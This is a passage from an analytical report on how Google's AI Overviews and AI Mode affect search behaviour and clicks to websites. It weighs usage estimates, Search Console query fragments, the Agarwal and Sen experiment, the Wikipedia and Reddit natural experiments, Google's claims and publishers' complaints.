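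Measuring the effect of the default needs a separate test. Google could start half the participants with the old design and half with the new one, and give everyone an equally obvious way to switch. If 90% of each group kept the design they started with, the default would explain nearly all of their choices. Strong evidence of a real preference for the new design would be 90% keeping it while only 40% kept the old one. Google says it extensively tests how people respond to changes in Search, so it may already have such data.

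## How many people continue into AI Mode

In October 2026, AI Mode accounted for about 7% of searches in one large dataset, and its use had grown several-fold. Google had counted more than a billion monthly AI Mode users in May. Neither figure shows how many people started from an AI Overview. The rough calculation below suggests that probably fewer than one in ten overviews leads to a conversation in AI Mode.

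### Similarweb's two sets of figures

The 7% comes from Similarweb, which estimates traffic to websites and apps. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reported on 2 December that AI Mode made up 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data, and that the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January. The 478% rise in the title means that use reached almost six times its starting level.

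Goodwin credits AI Overviews with the growth. Traffic data can show that someone went from a results page to AI Mode, but not whether they would have opened AI Mode another way otherwise. The figure also depends on whether tapping "Show more" on a phone counts as entering AI Mode.

Similarweb's earlier figures showed much less growth. Monthly visits to AI Mode rose 2.2-fold, from 126 million in June 2025 to 279 million in May 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Google’s AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026). A 478% rise from June 2025 would mean about 728 million visits in October 2026, 2.6 times as many as in May. This is possible, since Google brought the follow-up link to desktops in May. But the 478% may be measured from a different month, or it may refer to prompts instead of visits.

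Sources also disagree about the earlier trend. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* says AI Mode grew quickly, levelled off and "started to soften". The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, which covers the same Similarweb report, says visits were still rising. The 279 million figure doesn't show which is right, because a total that peaked in early spring and then slipped could still be more than double the previous June's. If use was softening by May, much of the growth reported in December probably came after May or from longer conversations.

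AI Mode also started from a low base. In 2025, iPullRank's *AI Mode Isn’t Sticky Yet* attributed low retention to the difficulty of finding AI Mode and returning to it. *Signals in the Clickstream* (Sussman, 2025) found that sessions per user dipped and then recovered between May and August, but found no sign that people were using AI Mode habitually. The follow-up link solves part of the difficulty of finding and returning to AI Mode, because people can now reach it without knowing that it exists.

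### Users, visits and searches

Suppose someone asks three questions in AI Mode on a Monday evening and one more on Thursday, and makes 36 ordinary searches in the same month.

| Measure | What this person adds |
|---|---|
| Monthly users | 1 |
| Daily users | 1 on Monday and 1 on Thursday |
| Visits, or sessions | 2 |
| Searches in AI Mode, or prompts | 4 |
| Prompts per session | 2 |
| AI Mode's share of searches | 4 of 40, or 10% |

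If this person asks twice as many questions per visit the next month, AI Mode's share of their searches rises to 8 of 44, or 18%, while the numbers of users and visits stay the same. Similarweb's 6.8% could therefore have grown a lot without anyone new trying AI Mode, especially because sessions more than doubled in length.

Google mostly reports how many people use AI Mode. It gave a figure of 75 million daily users for the third quarter of 2025, when AI Mode queries also doubled, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. In May 2026, *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026) put the total at over a billion monthly users worldwide. The daily and monthly figures can't be compared directly. A billion people who each used AI Mode once in a 31-day month would average only 32 million users a day, so the monthly figure alone doesn't prove that daily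 use rose.

It almost certainly rose, because Mohan also says that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Three doublings make an eightfold increase, while visits in Similarweb's data rose only 2.2-fold over roughly the same year. Longer sessions can explain some of the difference.

The rest probably comes from what Similarweb counts. Every monthly user makes at least one visit, so 279 million visits can't cover the same people as Google's billion users in May. Similarweb must have counted fewer countries, fewer devices or fewer ways of reaching AI Mode. Apps are one likely gap. The Next Web notes that the estimates exclude AI built into other apps, and Graphite's *Five Percent* reports that 83% of ChatGPT use takes place in mobile apps. The follow-up link worked only on phones until 19 May, so a count that missed Google's own app would have missed many of the people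 most likely to use the link.

Another figure of one billion appeared in October, but Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) makes clear that it refers to the Gemini app, Google's separate chatbot. Sundar Pichai gave it while announcing that the number of Google searches was growing at its fastest yearly rate in five years. That growth doesn't measure AI Mode use either, although AI Mode presumably contributes to it, because Google counts a reply in AI Mode, such as "yes please", as another search.

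Separate figures for AI Mode may become harder to get. Pichai (2026) spoke of "one seamless search experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode" in July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Haynes (2026) concluded in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that the two were merging with ordinary search into one product.

### How often there is an overview to continue from

People can continue from an overview into AI Mode only if Google shows them an overview. Similarweb reports that overviews appear on more than 43% of US searches, up from 15% a year earlier according to Shopifreaks. The Next Web puts the figure at nearly four in ten. SE Ranking found overviews for about 60% of the search phrases it checked.

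These results are compatible, because SE Ranking counts phrases and Similarweb estimates what people search for. In a made-up list of five phrases, one is the name of a shop, which people search for 600 times and which never produces an overview. The other four are questions, each searched 100 times, and they always produce one. Overviews then appear for four of the five phrases, or 80%, but for only 400 of the 1,000 searches, or 40%.

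The kind of search matters as well. With the rates that Xu and colleagues found for questions (64.7%) and for other searches (9.5%), the overall rate depends on the share of questions, q:

overview rate = 9.5% + 55.2% × q

Overviews appear for 37% of searches if half the searches are questions, and for 59% if nine in ten are. That range covers most of the gap between Similarweb's and SE Ranking's figures without any change in Google's behaviour. Xu and colleagues' overall rate was 13.7% because few of their searches were questions. Grossman and colleagues found overviews for 51.5% of real users' queries, which is between 37% and 59%.

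Similarweb's rate is the best of these for estimating how many people continue, since it reflects how often people make each search. In its October data, about 7 of every 100 searches were in AI Mode. If 43% of the other 93 showed an overview, there were about 40 overviews. Even if every AI Mode search had been a single follow-up to a different overview, only 17% of overviews would have led to one. If conversations averaged two prompts, which is a guess, the figure would fall to 8.5%.

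The true share is probably lower still, because some people open AI Mode from its tab or from Google's homepage. But it would be higher if Similarweb missed a lot of app use, or if overviews were rarer in October than its earlier report implies. Google could replace this estimate with the actual figure, since it knows how many people see an overview and how many then type a question.

### Replies that turn up as searches

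Website owners have found a more direct trace of these conversations. Google treats each message in AI Mode as a new query. If someone types "yes please" and the next answer links to a website, that website's owner may see an impression for the query "yes please" in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. (An impression means that Google showed a link to the site.)

In August, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Shows AI Mode Queries, Not In Generative AI Reports* (2026) covered one such case. Anastasia Kourou, a search specialist, had found the queries "yes", "yes go on" and "yes, pricing". John Mueller of Google confirmed that Search Console's main report includes data from AI Mode.

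Jan-Willem Bobbink then looked for these fragments on 155 websites, using data from June 2025 to September 2026. GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*, published in October, sorts them into three groups:

- replies, such as "yes" or "show me", which rose from 5.6 to 116 per million impressions
- follow-ups, such as "what about salary", which rose 39-fold to 4.56 per million, mostly after May 2026
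- questions that seem to address a listener, such as "is it good"

The first two groups are fairly convincing. Hardly anyone would open a search engine and type "yes please", and "what about salary" makes no sense without an earlier question about a job. Three in four German yes-replies also included a polite "bitte" or "gerne", which people have little reason to type into a search box. Some fragments will still be false matches, since "ja" and "si" can also be parts of brand names or abbreviations.

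The third group is by far the largest but much less certain, because people could always type "is it good" into ordinary search. All three groups together made up 0.13% of impressions, or 1,300 per million, and replies and follow-ups were only about a tenth of that even at their September levels. The 21-fold and 39-fold increases therefore describe small groups of queries, although these are the most likely to come from real conversations. The combined share of all three groups rose sevenfold on the typical site but fell across all sites combined, because a few very large sites account for most of the impressions.

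### Why the fragments undercount conversations

Most follow-up questions look like ordinary searches. In the earlier sleep example, "what happens to your heart rate during deep sleep" would be a follow-up, but nobody could tell that from a list of queries.

Google also hides rare queries to protect people's privacy, and people seldom phrase a follow-up the same way. *Yes, Go On* (Suganthan, 2026) reports that 57.7% of one website's recent impressions had no query text. In a January 2026 case study described in *How to Track Google AI Mode Traffic in Search Console*, Jean-Christophe Chouinard found that Google hid almost all the queries behind clicks from AI Mode.

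Suganthan calls the visible fragments a floor. That is right for the number of conversations, but the fragments may grow faster than the conversations do. Suppose Google shows a query only after 50 people have typed it. If 30 people type "yes, pricing" one month and 60 the next, the real number has doubled, but the visible number has gone from zero to 60. This could explain some of the 39-fold increase, since follow-ups started at only 0.12 per million. It might also explain why replies were absent from Suganthan's site until December 2025 and appeared every month from March 2026.

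Impressions also don't measure how many people continue into AI Mode. One "yes" can produce impressions for several websites if the answer links to all of them, so total impressions would rise if AI Mode included more links.

People also say "yes please" only in reply to an offer. If a new model ends more of its answers by offering to compare prices or explain further, more people will accept, even if no more of them use AI Mode. Rarer follow-ups like "What about salary" don't need an offer, so they are probably a better sign that people are continuing a search on their own initiative.

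### Did the follow-up link cause the growth?

The replies began to increase in late 2025 and rose faster from January 2026, which fits the launch of the link on phones reasonably well. But Google made several other changes in the same months:

| When | What Google changed | Replies per million impressions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Search Console began counting AI Mode | 5.6 |
| December 2025 | Worldwide phone test of the link; Gemini 3 Flash became AI Mode's default | Starting to rise |
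| 27 January 2026 | Link launched on phones; Gemini 3 became the default for overviews | Rising faster |
| April and early May | Small desktop test of the link | 130 to 138 |
| 19 May | Link launched on desktops; new search box; newer model in AI Mode | 68 in the week of 22 June |
| Late August | Some overviews began to expand without a tap | About 120 in September |

A new way of counting can't explain much of the growth, despite what the first row might suggest. Google added AI Mode to its totals in the month the study begins, as askstudies' *Google AI Mode traffic data comes to Search Console* (2025) reported, but the replies didn't start rising until months later.

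The fall in June is a bigger problem for the idea that the link drove the growth. Google had just extended the link to desktops, which should have increased replies, but they dropped to about half their spring peak. People may search differently in early summer, or the model that Google introduced in AI Mode on the same day may have made fewer offers, but neither explanation is established. Whatever the cause, something other than the link can halve the number of replies within weeks, and could presumably have raised it in January too.

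Follow-ups such as "what about salary" fit the May launch better, since most of their growth came after it. That growth also matches what Similarweb's two sets of figures seem to imply for the summer and autumn. But the new search box, which also led to AI Mode, launched on the same day as the desktop link. AI Mode was also reaching more people, including people in France from 22 July.

The link probably brought more people into AI Mode, because it put an obvious text box in front of many who had never looked for one. The timing can't show how much of the growth it caused.

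Search Console records whether a search came from a phone or a desktop, so the comparison of the two devices described earlier would work here too. If the link caused the growth, replies and follow-ups should have risen much faster on phones than on desktops before 19 May. Searches from France can be used to check for false matches. People there had no AI Mode until 22 July, so nearly every "oui" they searched before then must have been something other than a reply to it.

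## What happens to clicks on websites

When an AI Overview appears, people click on about 38% fewer links to websites, according to the best experiment so far. Conversations in AI Mode probably lead to even fewer clicks. Nobody has published whether Gemini 3's overviews reduce clicks more than the older model's did, although one team has data that might show this.

A website can lose visitors because Google shows an overview above its link, because a new model writes that overview, or because the searcher moves into AI Mode. Most published figures measure only the first of these effects, so they are of little use for judging the two changes of January 2026.

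### An experiment that hides the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the effect of showing an overview. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant installed a Chrome browser extension and kept it for up to two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

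The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. For 396 of them, Google looked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 got AI Mode instead of the ordinary results page.

| Clicks to websites per search | Google as usual | Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | – |
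| Other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 | – |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Share of all searches without a click | 60% | 50% | 70% |

The extension recorded when Google would have shown an overview, so the first row compares the same kind of search in both groups. The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 is the 38% reduction. The second row is a check using pages the extension didn't change, where clicks barely differed between the groups. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%.

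Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. On those pages, clicks on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. When Google placed the overview lower, people clicked as often as they did without one. Google chose the positions, though, so this doesn't prove that moving an overview down would restore the clicks.

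The 38% drop applies only to searches with an overview, which made up about 42% of the total. Across all searches, clicks fell by 19%. People who stayed for the full two weeks made about 51 clicks each with overviews and 60 without, a drop of about 15%. For websites as a group, the 15% to 19% range is more relevant.

Agarwal and Sen also conclude that overviews don't change how often people search, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out Google's argument that overviews encourage people to search. People with overviews made 98 searches on average, about five more than people without them. The standard error was 8.6, so the data are consistent with anything from 12 fewer searches to 22 more.

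Hiding the overviews did not change how satisfied people were with Google, and over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure. But the experiment covered only desktop computers, and people who take paid surveys may search differently from others. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) lists a second experiment, by Wang and colleagues, titled "AI in search reduces publisher referrals without improving user experience".

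### Wikipedia in English, German and French

A natural experiment on Wikipedia found a much smaller effect. Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this delay to compare search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French.

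Visits from search engines fell in every language during 2024, but they fell more in English. The average English article in the German comparison went from 4,222.13 visits a month to 3,559.10, and its German counterpart from 624.45 to 556.75. If English would otherwise have fallen by the same proportion as German, the effect of overviews is:

1 − (3,559.10 ÷ 4,222.13) ÷ (556.75 ÷ 624.45) = 5.45%

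The comparison with French gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan translate this into roughly 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month.

This also estimates the effect of showing overviews, but it includes many people who never saw one. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google has about 90% of the search market. If the whole 5% loss happened there, it was about 15% of American visits from Google. A 38% loss per overview would produce that 15% if Google showed overviews for 40% of those searches. That share may be too high for 2024, when overviews were less common, but readers in Britain and India also began to see them that August, so some of the loss may have happened there. The two studies may therefore be closer than their estimates of 5% and 38% appear.

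Agarwal and Sen point out a weakness in the comparison: something else may have affected the languages differently. For instance, the European football championship in Germany and the Paris Olympics, both in the summer of 2024, may have sent extra German and French readers to Wikipedia. The estimate also depends on the method. An earlier version of the paper put the fall in page views at about 15%, according to Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*.

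### Why Ahrefs found 58%

*AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026), a study from Ahrefs, gives the search industry's best-known estimate of how much overviews reduce clicks to the top-ranking page. Ahrefs published it on 4 February, a week after Gemini 3 became the default, but the data end in December 2025, so the estimate applies to overviews by the older models.

Ahrefs took 150,000 search phrases with overviews and 150,000 informational phrases without them, according to Ahrefs' *New Research*. It then worked out the 58% like this:

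1. It calculated average click-through rates on desktops for December 2023, before overviews were common, and for December 2025.
2. It measured how far the rate had dropped for phrases without overviews.
3. It applied the same drop to the other phrases, which gave a forecast of 0.037 clicks per impression.
4. It compared the forecast with the actual rate, which PPC Land gives as 0.016.

The experiment's closest equivalent is the first result below an overview at the top of the page, which lost 48% of its clicks. So the estimates differ by about ten percentage points, not twenty. Some of that difference may come from how Google chooses which searches get an overview. It presumably prefers questions that a few lines can answer, and those searches might have lost more clicks than others over two years anyway, for example to chatbots.

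The Pew Research Center's 2025 browsing study is now mostly of historical interest. People clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). The researchers did not claim that overviews caused the difference. People clicked on a source inside the overview in 1% of visits.

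Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse* found that about 20% of news searches with an overview led to a publisher's site, compared with 30% of those without. Scrunch attributed most of the gap to the kinds of searches for which Google shows overviews, and could not statistically distinguish the rest from zero. This explanation is plausible, but Scrunch sells services for AI search, and overviews may still reduce clicks by an amount it could not detect.

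Changes in which searches show overviews can also make clicks seem to recover, even if people aren't clicking more. AdExchanger cites Semrush data in which the share of searches without a click, among phrases with overviews, fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that click-through rates for informational searches *without* overviews rose from 2.93% to 3.97% during 2025.

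But suppose two searches with overviews have click rates of 1% and 3%, and three searches without them have rates of 5%, 9% and 10%. The averages are 2% and 8%. If Google adds an overview to the 5% search and nobody changes their behaviour, the averages become 3% and 9.5%. Both averages rise because one search has changed groups, so these trends are poor evidence about what people do when they see an overview.

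SISTRIX analysed more than 100 million search phrases and estimated that showing overviews reduces clicks to websites in Germany by 265 million a month, as PPC Land (2026) reported. The estimated losses were far above average for some health and information publishers.

### Whether Gemini 3 changed anything

A new model could increase or decrease clicks on websites. Overviews contained about a third more links in February than in early January, which gives people more to click on, but a more accurate or complete answer would give them less reason to click.

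Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, may already have the data to test whether Gemini 3's answers replace more website visits than the previous model's, because Google changed the default model during their experiment. People who joined in the first week finished before 27 January, and those who joined last did all their searching afterwards, so the effect of overviews could be calculated separately for each period. If overviews reduced clicks by 35% before the switch and 41% after it, for example, that would suggest that Gemini 3's answers replace more visits. The follow-up link would not affect the comparison, since desktop users didn't have it yet. However, the fault that removed many overviews' sources in late January would affect it, and the estimate for each period would be less precise than the one for the whole experiment. Agarwal and Sen did not include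 this comparison in their registered plans, and they haven't published it.

*Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026* (Goodwin, 2026) reported on 30 November that the click-through rate of the first result had fallen by 44%. The rate fell by 88% on desktops and 3% on phones, so the combined figure describes neither device. It also does not isolate the effect of Gemini 3.

Neither of the January 2026 changes explains this pattern well. The follow-up link should have reduced clicks on phones first, and Gemini 3 reached phones and desktops on the same day. A better explanation is that Google began expanding overviews automatically on desktops in August, though it expands only some of them.

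An 88% fall is also so large that a change in counting seems likely. The second result on desktops now has a higher click-through rate than the first, which is hard to explain if people are only clicking less. The data may count an overview at the top of the page as position 1. Each of its fifteen or so sources could then add an impression at that position, nearly all without a click, and the average click-through rate would fall sharply even if the first ordinary link kept most of its visitors. Whatever the explanation, the figure reflects both the spread of overviews and a year of changes to their design and models.

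### Clicks inside AI Mode

People in the experiment's AI Mode group clicked on 0.36 websites per search, about 30% fewer than people using Google as usual. This is the experiment's only result relevant to moving people into AI Mode, and Agarwal and Sen call it exploratory.

Many people in this group dropped out. Some installed other extensions to get plain links back. Those who stayed were probably more comfortable with AI than average, and overviews reduced clicks more among such people, so the result may overstate how much AI Mode would reduce clicks among users in general. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, which biases the result in the opposite direction by making clicks per search look higher.

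*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) repeats an estimate that 93% of searches in AI search modes end without a click, compared with 70% in the experiment. Much of the gap could be because the experiment sent every search to AI Mode, including those by people who only wanted to reach a particular website and would click its link anyway. People who choose AI Mode are more likely to have a question, which the answer may settle.

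The follow-up link's effect on website clicks depends on what people would have done without it, so neither figure fully measures that effect. Websites may lose a click when a follow-up replaces an ordinary search, but if the searcher would never have asked the question otherwise, any click from AI Mode is a gain.

A rough calculation suggests that websites still lose far fewer clicks to the link than to the overviews themselves. At the experiment's rates, websites lose about 230 clicks for every 1,000 overviews. By the earlier estimate, at most about 85 of those overviews lead to a conversation. If each conversation produces 0.36 clicks and replaces an ordinary search that would have produced 0.52, websites lose another 14 clicks. If it produces only 0.07, in line with the 93% figure, they lose 38. This leaves out people on phones who tap "Show more" just to finish reading the overview and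 then find the search results covered. Nobody has published a measurement of how many clicks websites lose this way, and it could be more than they lose to the conversations.

A natural experiment on Reddit covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google's ordinary search results include Reddit's general and adult-content communities, but its overviews use only the general ones. Zhang and colleagues compared 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. They set the start of the experiment at 15 August 2024, when overviews reached six more countries. Daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones.

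The gain was 2.3 times as large in communities about opinions and personal experience as in those about facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a summary can completely answer a factual question, but a summary of a discussion only makes people want to read the discussion itself. After AI Mode arrived, the extra gain for experience-based communities disappeared for comments and shrank by 59% for the number of commenters. A conversation with AI Mode can apparently replace some discussions that a short summary can't.

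This supports publishers' worries about AI Mode, but the data cover comments rather than clicks, and most people who visit Reddit never comment. It is also unclear how far the findings about Reddit apply to other websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute the gain to how often overviews cite Reddit, but Grossman and colleagues found in December 2025 that overviews used Reddit much less than ordinary results did.

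### Clicks on links in AI answers

Around 1 December 2026, Google began to show site owners how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and AI Mode together. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) compared ten sites and found that the click-through rate for these AI features was less than half that of web search. In *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026), some site owners reported worse rates than in normal search, but others reported the same or better rates.

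Much of the disagreement may come from mixing different pages. Mankle (2026), in *Google AI CTR Benchmarks [143-Site Study]*, collected data from 143 sites. Apparently from the same data, Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, reported that the AI rate was lower for whole sites but higher when one compared the same pages. Both can be true, as an invented site shows:

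| | Ordinary results: clicks / impressions | AI answers: clicks / impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 300 / 1,000 (30%) | 5 / 50 (10%) |
| Guides | 90 / 9,000 (1%) | 39 / 1,950 (2%) |
| Whole site | 390 / 10,000 (3.9%) | 44 / 2,000 (2.2%) |

People who search for a company by name usually click on its homepage, which raises the click rate for ordinary search results across the whole site. AI answers rarely link to homepages, so they get few of these clicks, even though their links to guides have a higher click rate than ordinary results do.

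None of these click rates measures how many clicks a website loses to an overview. A guide could get a respectable 2% click rate on its link in an overview and still lose more visitors than it gains, because others read the overview and leave. In the experiment, links inside overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks, far too few to replace the lost clicks.

### One site opts out

Before Google released these numbers, the search specialist Cyrus Shepard estimated them for one site by removing it from Google's AI answers, using a setting Google had introduced worldwide in August 2026. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the site disappeared from AI answers within an hour and returned almost as quickly when the test ended 28 days later.

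Search Console showed that the site normally got 500 to 1,000 impressions a day in AI answers, about 10% of its total, but did not yet show clicks from those answers separately. Shepard therefore compared total clicks with and without the AI links and attributed the difference to those links. By this estimate, the links had a click-through rate of about 0.9%, compared with 0.4% for the site overall, and brought about 21% of its clicks from Google. Southern (2026) reported the result to a wider audience in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*.

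Shepard also reports that ordinary listings got about 2.3% more clicks while the site appeared in AI answers, and suggests that people trust a name more when they see it twice. The numbers look too small to establish this. At the middle of the range, the site got around 30 clicks a day from Google, or 840 in four weeks. About 660 of them came from ordinary listings, and 2.3% of 660 is 15 clicks. Totals of this size vary by about 26 clicks by chance (roughly the square root of 660). Shepard found the gain strongest on pages with the most AI visibility, which is some support, but the gain might easily be due to chance.

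The 21% represents about 175 clicks, which is too many for this kind of chance to explain. But a site's traffic also changes with the season, the news and Google's rankings, and a test on a single site has no comparison group. Shepard's range for the click rate, 0.7% to 1.1%, allows a share anywhere from about 16% to 26%. The site had also worked hard to get AI systems to cite it, so other sites may have much less to lose. Shepard gives similar warnings. A better test would opt out a random half of a few hundred sites.

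Even that test would not measure any of the three effects, because when a site opts out, Google still shows the overview and, as Search Engine Land put it, simply cites someone else. Shepard measured what a site gains from a link in an overview that people will see anyway. Overviews could reduce clicks to websites by 38%, and a site could still lose even more clicks by opting out.

Other evidence on visibility is mixed. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests*, reports that in one company's page tests, most changes that altered how often pages appeared in AI answers had no clear effect on their traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that publishers who blocked AI companies' crawlers lost traffic overall, but blocking crawlers is a different decision from leaving Google's overviews. The study also relied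 on traffic estimates from outside companies, which smooth their data and fill gaps with information from other sources. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) uses simulations to show how such estimates can go wrong. In one simulation, the reported traffic rose while the true traffic fell.

### What publishers report

DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator in 2025 that overviews had reduced its click-through rate by up to 89%. This worst-case figure is the most alarming of the publishers' figures. The company's MailOnline site reported a 56% fall for top search phrases, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Mode Is Causing Web Chaos And Traffic To Drop*.

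Neither number is a fall in the newspaper's total traffic. Suppose a news site gets 100,000 visits a month, 40,000 of them from Google:

| Where visits come from | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with the worst losses | 2,000 | −89% | 220 |
| Other searches with an overview | 10,000 | −40% | 6,000 |
| Searches without an overview | 28,000 | none | 28,000 |
| Apps, newsletters, direct visits and the rest | 60,000 | none | 60,000 |
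| Total | 100,000 | −5.8% | 94,220 |

The site could truthfully report that clicks had fallen by up to 89%, that it had lost 14% of its visits from Google, or that its total traffic was down 6%. With the same losses per search, a site that gets nearly all its traffic from Google would be far worse off.

Groups of publishers have reported smaller declines than DMG's worst case. Google traffic to 19 members of Digital Content Next, an American trade body, fell by an average of 10% over eight weeks in May and June 2025, according to heise online's *Google's AI overviews cause up to 25 percent drop in traffic*. Digiday reported that many British magazines told the Professional Publishers Association their click-through rates had fallen by 10% to 25% in a year, even where their search rankings were stable. The British figures are more convincing because a fall in rankings can't explain the declines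 where rankings were stable.

Data from Chartbeat, an analytics company, show a larger loss. AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* reports that visits from Google Search fell 34% between 2024 and 2025, and 60% for small publishers, while total traffic to publishers fell 6%. The 34% and 6% falls are consistent if Google Search had supplied about 18% of visits and little else changed. The search figures include the effects of everything that changed search traffic that year, such as changes in ranking and in what people wanted to read.

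Traffic changes over several years are even harder to attribute to AI Overviews. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Google had not launched AI Overviews for the general public during the first two of those three years.

France got AI Overviews and AI Mode on the same day in July 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far* reports that Le Monde has seen no sudden fall in its audience since then, and that the French press association APIG, which had filed a complaint in August, has seen no massive effect either. Le Monde also gets readers through its app, so it may have less at stake than a site that relies on search. Because both products launched together, a later fall wouldn't show which one caused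 it.

### Google's case

Google disputes that its AI features have sharply reduced traffic to websites. In August 2025, Reid wrote in Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total ordinary clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. Reid also said Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which people don't quickly return to the results. Reid attributed reports of dramatic declines to flawed methods, isolated examples and traffic changes that came before the AI features.

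Google released no data with these claims. It did not give the number of clicks, the share that counted as quality clicks, or how quickly someone has to return to the search results for a click not to count as a quality click.

The first claim could be true even if overviews take many clicks away from websites. Similarweb estimated that overviews appeared on about 15% of American searches in mid-2025. If each overview reduced clicks by 38%, total clicks would fall by about 6%, and 6% more searches would offset the loss. Similarweb reported a year later that the share was 43%, and at that level searches would have to grow by nearly 20%. So clicks may have been stable in August 2025 but not since. Even if the total was stable, news sites could have lost clicks to video and forums.

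The claim about quality is easier to test, and the experiment contradicts it. Google's later version of the claim, reported by Search Engine Journal in June 2026, is that overviews remove "bounce clicks" rather than useful visits. If so, the clicks that remain should be better on average. For example, if 12 of every 61 clicks were bounces and overviews removed those first, the 23 clicks they remove would include all 12, leaving none among the other 38. But *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that Agarwal and Sen found no measurable difference in bounce rates, time on the site or returns to search. The lost clicks were apparently about as good as those that remained. Google could still be right about phones, which the experiment did not cover.

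Google has not updated its claim about stable clicks with figures for 2026. In June, it announced the opt-out setting in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* and warned that sites using it would get no traffic from AI features, but did not say how much traffic those features send. The click reports of December show this traffic for individual sites. They can't settle the argument over total clicks, because they don't count people who read the overview and stayed on Google.

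## What publishers and search specialists object to

Most search specialists who commented on the follow-up link disliked it because they expected people to stay in AI Mode for questions that used to bring up a new page of links. Google says people prefer the new design and ask more questions overall. Both sides could be right, since the dispute is largely about how many follow-up questions replace an ordinary search and how many are questions people would never have asked otherwise. Nobody has measured this.

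### Older complaints

Publishers' trade bodies have said much less about the link to AI Mode than search specialists have. The trade bodies' main complaint is that Google writes answers from publishers' articles without paying for them or giving publishers a real way to refuse. This complaint goes back at least to AI Mode's American launch in May 2025, when the News/Media Alliance, a US trade body, called the product "theft" (Roth, *News publishers call Google’s AI Mode ‘theft’*). When AI Mode launched in Britain that July, Press Gazette cited the media consultant David Buttle, who thought Google was giving up its position as "a friend to publishers".

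Two publishers' groups have made complaints that would apply even if Google had not linked AI Overviews to AI Mode. Around the time the link launched, the News/Media Alliance issued a statement about Google's plan to explore an opt-out. The News Media Association, whose British members publish about 900 titles, objected to AI Overviews and AI Mode together in its response to the UK competition authority.

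Barry Schwartz has been the most persistent critic of the link itself. Schwartz called the first, unannounced test "obviously not great for publishers" in Search Engine Roundtable in October 2025, and later complained about the December test, the January launch and the overviews that began expanding automatically in August. But Schwartz welcomed Google's May 2026 changes to links within its AI answers in *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026).

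### Losing the second results page

The main objection has three steps:

1. A person with another question used to type it into the search box and get a new page of links.
2. Some of those pages led to a visit to a website.
3. AI Mode answers the same question with fewer visits.

EMARKETER's *Google expands AI Overviews, deepening zero-click search behavior* argued that searches without a click could become "zero-click sessions", in which a person researches a whole subject without leaving Google. Jibon Kumar Jith, who manages search work at the agency Rooy SEO, made a very similar point in May, when Google brought the link to desktops and announced AI agents for Search, calling the follow-up box a trap that locks people into a "zero-click loop". *What Google's expanded AI features mean for publishers* (Brooker, 2026) collected Jith's reaction and several others.

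Barry Adams, a consultant to news publishers, expected "maybe a little bit more traffic loss" beyond what overviews had already caused. Adams thought Google would still show ordinary results and Top Stories boxes to people looking for news, and that breaking news was fairly safe because someone has to report it before AI can summarise it. Steve Wilson-Beales, another consultant, called the update "one more nail in the coffin" for publishers who depend on broad searches. But Wilson-Beales also thought AI answers had already taken much of that traffic, so the two differ mostly in tone.

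The experiment by Agarwal and Sen gives Adams some support. An ordinary search that showed an overview led to 0.38 clicks, hardly more than the 0.36 in AI Mode. A follow-up therefore costs websites very little if the search it replaces would have shown an overview anyway. It costs more if that search would have shown only links, since those searches led to 0.63 clicks. Xu and colleagues found overviews for about 65% of searches phrased as questions, so a typical replaced search might have produced:

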